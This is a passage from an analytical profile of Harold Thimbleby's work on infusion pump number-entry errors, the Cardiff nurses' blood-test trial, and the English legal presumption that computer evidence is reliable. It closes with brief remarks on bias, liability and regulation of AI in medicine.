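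Number entry was one of CHI+MED's three main themes, along with how people actually use devices and how to check a design before anyone relies on it. Its researchers combined laboratory experiments with observation in hospitals to study, for example, what happens when a nurse is called away halfway through setting up a pump. To check a design, Masci, Ayoub, Thimbleby and colleagues wrote a mathematical specification of the controls for a pain-relief pump (*Model-Based Development of the Generic PCA Infusion Pump User Interface Prototype*, 2013). They used a theorem prover to verify the specification against the FDA's safety requirements, then generated a working prototype from it, much as Thimbleby had earlier generated manuals and code from a device's states and button presses.

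CHI+MED reports that the FDA began applying the programme's research when assessing pumps, that the British regulator started work on human factors in response, and that at least one hospital used the findings to decide what to buy. *Impact on procurement and training by research on the interaction design*, a case study by Lee, Meagher and Curzon, describes the programme's influence on buying and training. These accounts come largely from people involved in the programme, and they cover what organisations did rather than whether fewer patients came to harm, which is harder to establish.

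### Querying a tenfold change

Thimbleby's simplest proposal deals with errors like the 68. If a patient has been doing well on 10 mL per hour and a nurse types 100, the pump should flag the change and prompt the nurse to confirm it. He told Archives of IT in 2023 that pumps just accepted the 100.

Some pumps already had a similar check. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps gave an alert when a new rate differed from the old one by more than a set percentage. There were about 20 such alerts for every 100 infusions that used the safety software, and staff overrode 97.8% of them. This supports the objection that people learn to ignore frequent warnings. Staff did change the settings after 55,601 of the alerts, though no one can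 tell from the data how many of those changes prevented harm. The researchers work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer, and studied only one type of pump.

These figures are stronger evidence against sensitive alerts than against Thimbleby's proposal. Nurses often change rates deliberately, and an alert that appears in a fifth of infusions is almost certainly triggered by changes far smaller than tenfold. A tenfold threshold would produce many fewer alerts, though staff might still dismiss the rare important one out of habit, particularly if it looked like all the others.

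Another objection is that many pumps already check doses against a drug library, a list of drugs with limits set by the hospital. Staff can override a "soft" limit but not a "hard" one. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, a study of more than 370,000 infusions for newborns and infants, found that hard limits stopped 160 attempts to give too much, some at many times the maximum dose. Staff overrode 79% of the soft alerts.

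The tenfold query is still useful when a pump has a library. A rate of 68 may be acceptable for one patient and dangerous for another, and the library's limits may allow it for both. Staff in the Baxter study also ran about 4% of infusions without the library. The query compares the new rate with the patient's previous rate, so it doesn't help when a nurse starts a new infusion. It would be sensible to have both checks, with hard limits for doses that nobody should receive.

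Pumps still have more basic problems. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 trained nurses to perform 12 tasks on a Chinese pump in a simulated intensive care unit. The researchers recorded 79 difficult operations, 9 near misses and 36 failures. Thirteen of the failures involved fitting a handle or clamp, but in seven the nurses missed an alarm or failed to deal with it, in five they never started the infusion, and in two they entered a wrong number. The nurses nevertheless gave the pump 6.3 out of 7 for ease of use. The study tested only one pump in a quiet laboratory, so it cannot show how common such problems are, but it does support Thimbleby's view that a device people find easy to use may still be unsafe.

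### *Fix IT*

In *Fix IT: See and Solve the Problems of Digital Healthcare* (2021), Thimbleby extends the argument from pumps to digital healthcare. He argues that bugs harm patients, and that hospitals blame staff because they don't recognise the bugs, which leaves the faulty system in place. His cases include a radiographer imprisoned after a program miscalculated radiation doses, mistakes that the millennium date bug caused over Down's syndrome, and the nurses at whose trial he gave evidence.

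Thimbleby compares healthcare with the car industry before Ralph Nader, the American campaigner who published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. Manufacturers used to blame drivers for accidents. If a handbrake failed on a hill, they said the driver should have turned the front wheels towards the kerb. Nader asked why they didn't make a handbrake that worked. Manufacturers eventually accepted that cars must protect drivers when they have accidents, and added seat belts, crumple zones and airbags. Thimbleby wants the same change in healthcare. He likes the example of cash machines, which return the card before they dispense the money. This stopped people from leaving their cards behind, without anyone having to retrain them.

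The comparison with cars works well as an argument about design, but the evidence is harder to collect in a hospital. A car crash is obvious, whereas a patient who gets the wrong dose is usually ill already, and if the patient dies, a doctor may blame the illness.

Thimbleby blames poor regulation most of all. He told ICT&health that developers do not have to be competent and that digital healthcare has no equivalent of a car's annual safety test. This overstates how lax the rules are, since an international standard requires manufacturers to study how people use their devices. His own work suggests that the rules exist but do too little. Denise Melanson died after nurses set her chemotherapy pump to 28.8 mL per hour instead of 1.2. They had forgotten to divide by 24, and 28.8 was one of more than 20 numbers on the drug label. Investigators later gave the same model of pump to six nurses,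 and three of them entered wrong data. The experiment took two hours, and the manufacturer could have done it before selling the pump.

He also blames buyers, whose attraction to new technology he calls "cat thinking", because a purring cat makes its owner happy and less inclined to think critically. With Lewis and Williams he proposed safety ratings for medical devices, like the European labels that show a tyre's stopping distance. Simulations like the one in 2015 could supply some of the scores.

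Thimbleby accepts that the book is biased, since most of its stories are disasters, but replies that the success stories have little evidence behind them either. The cases show that serious faults exist and that investigators can miss them, but not whether computers do more harm than the paper systems they replaced. Thomas and Thimbleby cite one direct comparison, in which the death rate among children at one hospital rose from 2.80% to 6.57% after it introduced a new computer system. They concede that the fault may have been in how that particular system was set up.

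*Fix IT* won the British Medical Association's award for the best general medicine book, and Swansea University quotes the judges as saying that everyone in healthcare should read it. The Royal College of Physicians asked entrants for the Fix IT Prize to show how they had used human factors, user-centred design and formal methods, and accepted teams from outside the college. In 2025 the college gave its Harold Thimbleby award to a project at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital that cares for heart patients through virtual wards.

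Thimbleby's father died in hospital in 2014. An anaesthetist admitted to Thimbleby, in tears, that he had made a mistake, but Thimbleby says the official incident report concealed it. Thimbleby and his wife, Prue, made a two-minute film about his father, which the hospital now uses to train new staff in reporting incidents.

The couple's 2024 booklet, *Patient Safety — Stories for a Digital World*, sets out changes they want in the management and regulation of digital healthcare. It also has practical advice for people caught up in safety investigations and possible legal proceedings.

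## Computer evidence, blame and AI in medicine

When Archives of IT asked Thimbleby what he was proudest of, he chose his work as an expert witness, explaining technical evidence to courts. He compared it to examining a very thick PhD thesis, except that somebody might go to prison. One lawyer asked him to check the phone data of a person who had worked for the British Army in Kabul. He has written in most detail about the 2015 trial of two nurses in Cardiff.

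### The missing blood tests

The nurses worked on a stroke ward at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend, south Wales. A stroke can disrupt a patient's control of diabetes and make them less likely to notice the symptoms, so nurses there test blood sugar regularly. They put a drop of blood on a test strip, read the result from a handheld meter and write it on a paper chart. The meter keeps its own copy and sends it to the hospital's database when someone puts the meter in a dock.

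Police compared the charts with the database and found readings on paper that had no match. According to Thimbleby (2018), in *Misunderstanding IT*, the hospital disciplined about 70 nurses. Five faced charges of wilful neglect, and two of them pleaded not guilty. The prosecution said that one had invented readings for six patients and the other for four. Its reasoning was roughly this:

1. If a nurse had tested the patient, the computer system would have a record of the test.
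2. It has no such record.
3. So the nurse did not test the patient and made up the number on the chart.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Thimbleby began with the second and found that the police were right. The readings were not in the data, and neither were any similar readings, which might have appeared if a nurse had miscopied a digit or a meter's clock had been wrong. The case therefore depended on the first premise.

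### From the meter to the reject folder

Judge Tom Crowther described what happened to the data in his ruling, *R v Cahill; R v Pugh* (2017). The published version is headed 14 October 2014, but he gave the ruling on 14 October 2015.

When a nurse docked a meter, the hospital's software checked each result. Results in the expected form went to the PrecisionWeb database, and from there to the patient's electronic record. The rest went to a reject folder, where they stayed until somebody sorted them out by hand. A nurse could therefore do a test and write down the right number without the result reaching the database.

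This could happen for ordinary reasons. The hospital's server regularly gave its PCs new network addresses, and uploads failed until PrecisionWeb had matched them up again. Nurses were also supposed to scan their own ID and then the patient's, but some took a shortcut and scanned their own twice, which the meter accepted. Thimbleby found about 700 of these double scans under 200 nurse IDs, a quarter of all the nurse IDs in the database. The prosecution planned to use them as evidence of bad character. They look more like a use error that the equipment allowed, since the meter still gave a correct reading and the nurses did not know that the system would reject it. Crowther found it "striking" that the hospital had not turned on available features that would have tied every test to a patient.

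The prosecution's original exhibit was a selective export from PrecisionWeb with 131,087 records, of which 130,978 were blood glucose readings. After the experts questioned it, the prosecution supplied what it said was the entire database. The two datasets largely matched, but neither included the reject folder. The prosecution produced a copy of that folder only during the hearing. It had been among the case papers from an early stage, but nobody had realised it mattered.

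Crowther adjourned the hearing so that Thimbleby and the other expert, Phillip Starling of the ECRI Institute, a non-profit healthcare research agency, could examine the folder together. After two days they reported that it contained 18,546 rejected tests, none of which matched the missing readings. This would have helped the prosecution if the folder had been complete, but file names suggested that somebody or something had deleted files several times. The folder also contained empty files, which the format forbids.

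The daily totals were also odd. Thimbleby's graphs show that accepted tests rose and fell with the number of patients, dipping in August and on Christmas Day. But rejected tests stayed at zero for long periods and then briefly reached almost twice the number of accepted ones. The experts jointly concluded that the folder had lost significant amounts of data, and said they could not think of an explanation consistent with the data being reliable.

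A support specialist from Abbott, which made the meters and the database, then gave evidence. He had visited the hospital in 2013 because its server was underpowered and needed regular rebooting. While there, he had moved some rejected readings back into the main database. He did not know about any investigation and kept no notes. He could not remember which staff IDs he had searched for or explain how the software decided what to reject.

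### What the judge decided

Crowther compared the data to a stream that splits in two, with one branch running into a tank and the other into an open pool that may lose water. The court could not conclude from a missing record that a test had never reached the system unless it knew what both the tank and the pool had held.

He therefore excluded the searches of the database and the reject folder, under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, as more prejudicial than probative, meaning more likely to mislead the jury than to prove anything. The prosecution had suggested leaving the experts' evidence to the jury. Crowther called this "unrealistic and faintly desperate", given how technical the subject was and how much the experts agreed.

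Crowther did not find that the nurses had done the missing tests. He left the prosecution free to continue if it believed the meters' own memories were a complete record. The prosecution offered no evidence. Thimbleby says in his account for the Royal College of Physicians that the judge then directed the jury to find the nurses not guilty.

The meters would have been hard to rely on. Thimbleby notes that they moved between wards, and that the police had failed to seize at least two that had been docked on this ward. Each meter could store only about 2,000 readings, but the database showed that some had done nearly 5,000 tests.

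Later accounts include claims that are not in the ruling. Swansea University says that Abbott's chief engineer deleted the crucial data and that the nurses were in custody during the trial. The ruling describes a support specialist who moved records, but it makes no finding about who deleted any and does not mention the nurses being in custody. Thimbleby's paper also treats it as fact that Abbott's engineer deleted data. It cites a passage from the ruling as support without mentioning that Crowther was summarising the defence's argument there.

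### Three guilty pleas

The other three nurses had pleaded guilty before anyone examined the reject folder. Crowther sentenced them too, as The Independent reports in *Two nurses jailed for neglect after faking patients' blood glucose test results*. They had made 81 false entries between them. Two went to prison, for eight months and four months, and the third received a community order. Crowther called their actions "a clear-eyed and calculated deception". The health board said no patient had come to harm.

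Thimbleby's first reaction to the case was that if so many nurses seemed to have done the same thing, there was probably a common cause, such as a computer fault. He suspects that the investigators were not surprised to reach 70 suspects because each new one added only one to a number they had already accepted. He accepts that some of the 70 may have been negligent.

This is a good reason to check the computers first, and it fits the double scanning well. It is less convincing as a defence of all 70 nurses, because a common cause need not be a computer. Nurses on busy night shifts could also have learned from one another to skip tests, and the guilty pleas suggest that at least a few did.

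After the trial, the hospital resumed disciplinary proceedings against one nurse using the same data. It argued that a disciplinary hearing needs less proof than a criminal trial. The hearing concluded from the database that the nurse had not done nine of one patient's blood tests.

A lower standard of proof helps only if somebody knows how often the system loses a genuine test. If it lost one in a hundred at random, the chance of losing all nine would be negligible, and the missing readings would be strong evidence against the nurse. But a changed network address could affect a whole upload, so nine readings might disappear together, and nobody at the hearing could have known how likely that was.

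Angela Hopkins reviewed the health board's blood-test investigations in 2016, and the board published the review in 2017. Thimbleby complains that internal reviews dismissed the problem because the hospital had since bought a wifi-based system. He argues that the real problem was that nobody was managing the data.

Thimbleby's own remedy is simple: the meter would give every test a serial number. If the database had tests 41 and 43 from a meter but not 42, anyone could see that one was missing. If there were no gaps, it would be much harder to blame the computer. A hospital could use the numbers to clear nurses who had done their tests and identify those who hadn't. Thimbleby also points out that a paperless hospital would never have found the discrepancy, because it would have had no charts to compare with the database.

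### The presumption of computer reliability

English law presumes that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it did not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) gives the history. Under section 69 of the 1984 Act, anyone who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the other side then has to prove that it worked.

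Thimbleby sees why the rule exists. He told Archives of IT that if drivers could question whether every speed camera worked, courts would fall into "a bottomless pit". In *The terrifying truth about the Horizon scandal*, he adds that people would also contest parking tickets and bank fees, and that courts can't be expected to follow arguments about bugs. The government has similarly said that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow cases down, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*.

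His main objection is that defendants have to find evidence of a fault when the prosecution or the manufacturer has the records. If defendants ask for the records without knowing what is in them, lawyers can refuse the request as a "fishing expedition". He also thinks the presumption conflicts with how companies sell software. In a guest post for the Bar Council, which represents barristers, he notes that CrowdStrike's software crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and that the company sold it "as-is", without any warranty. This is a weaker argument, because a disclaimer limits what a company has to pay and is little evidence of how often its product fails.

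Crowther did not discuss the presumption in the Cardiff case, and he excluded the data under a power that judges already had, so the case is not a simple example of the presumption at work. A computer can also mislead a court while working correctly. The hospital's IT staff had set the system to reject tests without a valid patient ID, which Thimbleby considers a sensible choice. Even if the software was working as intended, a jury could have wrongly concluded that a missing record meant a test had not been done.

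The Post Office scandal is a more direct example. Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, reported false losses at post offices, and courts convicted hundreds of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Thimbleby worked with barristers who were helping the sub-postmasters. That work led to a paper by the barrister Paul Marshall, Thimbleby and seven others on how courts should handle computer evidence (IALS, *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, 2020). They sent it to the Ministry of Justice in November 2020.

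According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government says that the Post Office cases went wrong because of deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. A different presumption would not stop a determined liar, but if the Post Office had needed to show that Horizon was reliable, keeping its fault records secret would have made its case harder to prove.

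### Attempts to change the rule

Baroness Kidron proposed removing the presumption in April 2024, and a Labour peer supported her. By December that peer was the minister responding to another attempt to remove it, as Lord Arbuthnot pointed out in a debate (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Its examples of evidence that would be covered include reporting based on records that hospital staff enter into handheld devices, which is very close to the Cardiff case.

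Baroness Chakrabarti then proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, which the House of Lords debated on 10 March 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), it would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence in any of three situations:

- Nobody challenges it.
- The court thinks that nobody could reasonably challenge it.
- The court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable.

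This largely answers the objection about speed cameras, since most drivers would not challenge the camera and the court could dismiss hopeless challenges. Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister about stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and said that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. A meeting had left Arbuthnot with the impression that the minister wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than through legislation. In September 2026 the Ministry of Justice still showed no outcome from its call for evidence, although it had promised a summary of the responses.

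Thimbleby goes further in his Bar Council post and proposes reversing the presumption. Courts would accept computer evidence only with certificates that the system was fit for purpose and that qualified people had handled the evidence properly. Developers, police and expert witnesses would need accreditation. His model is the Medical Act of 1858, which let patients tell qualified doctors from unqualified ones.

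A certificate for the product alone would not have helped in Cardiff, because the meters already carried the European CE safety mark and the problem was how the hospital had set up and looked after its data. The certificate for handling the evidence would have been more useful, because before the trial somebody would have had to account for the Abbott specialist's changes. But certifying every system would cost far more than Chakrabarti's scheme, which would require proof only when there was a reasonable challenge.

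### AI in medicine

In the January 2023 interview, Mori asked Thimbleby about the potential and the risks of AI in healthcare. Thimbleby started with a benefit, which is that AI has made existing bias visible. AI systems that treat Black patients worse than white patients have learned from records of what people did, and he thinks people can do something about the bias now that they can see it. This depends on somebody checking the results for different groups, since a biased system that nobody checks will repeat the bias on more patients.

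He also worried that people would assume the AI was right. He said some clinicians felt that AI for reading breast X-rays was competing with their authority. The evidence on accuracy has improved a good deal since then. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms.

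The trial does not settle Thimbleby's other concern, which was who is liable when something goes wrong. A patient's lawyer can ask why the doctor did not notice the mistake if the doctor followed wrong advice from the AI, or why the hospital bought the AI if the doctor overruled correct advice. Better average results probably make the second case harder to defend, because a doctor needs a good reason to ignore a system with a good record. Thimbleby also pointed out that the doctor is one person, while the company behind the AI has thousands of employees and plenty of lawyers.

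His more recent comments on AI are mostly about law and regulation. In the Bar Council post he criticises a 2025 Ministry of Justice policy paper for promising benefits from AI "as AI technologies mature", and asks why the ministry plans to adopt something it admits is immature. *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* (Thimbleby, 2025) argues that AI will make healthcare and the law more complicated, and that people will then want more AI to deal with the complications. He made much the same point about hospital computers in 2023, when he told Mori that a hospital that computerises a mess gets a faster mess.
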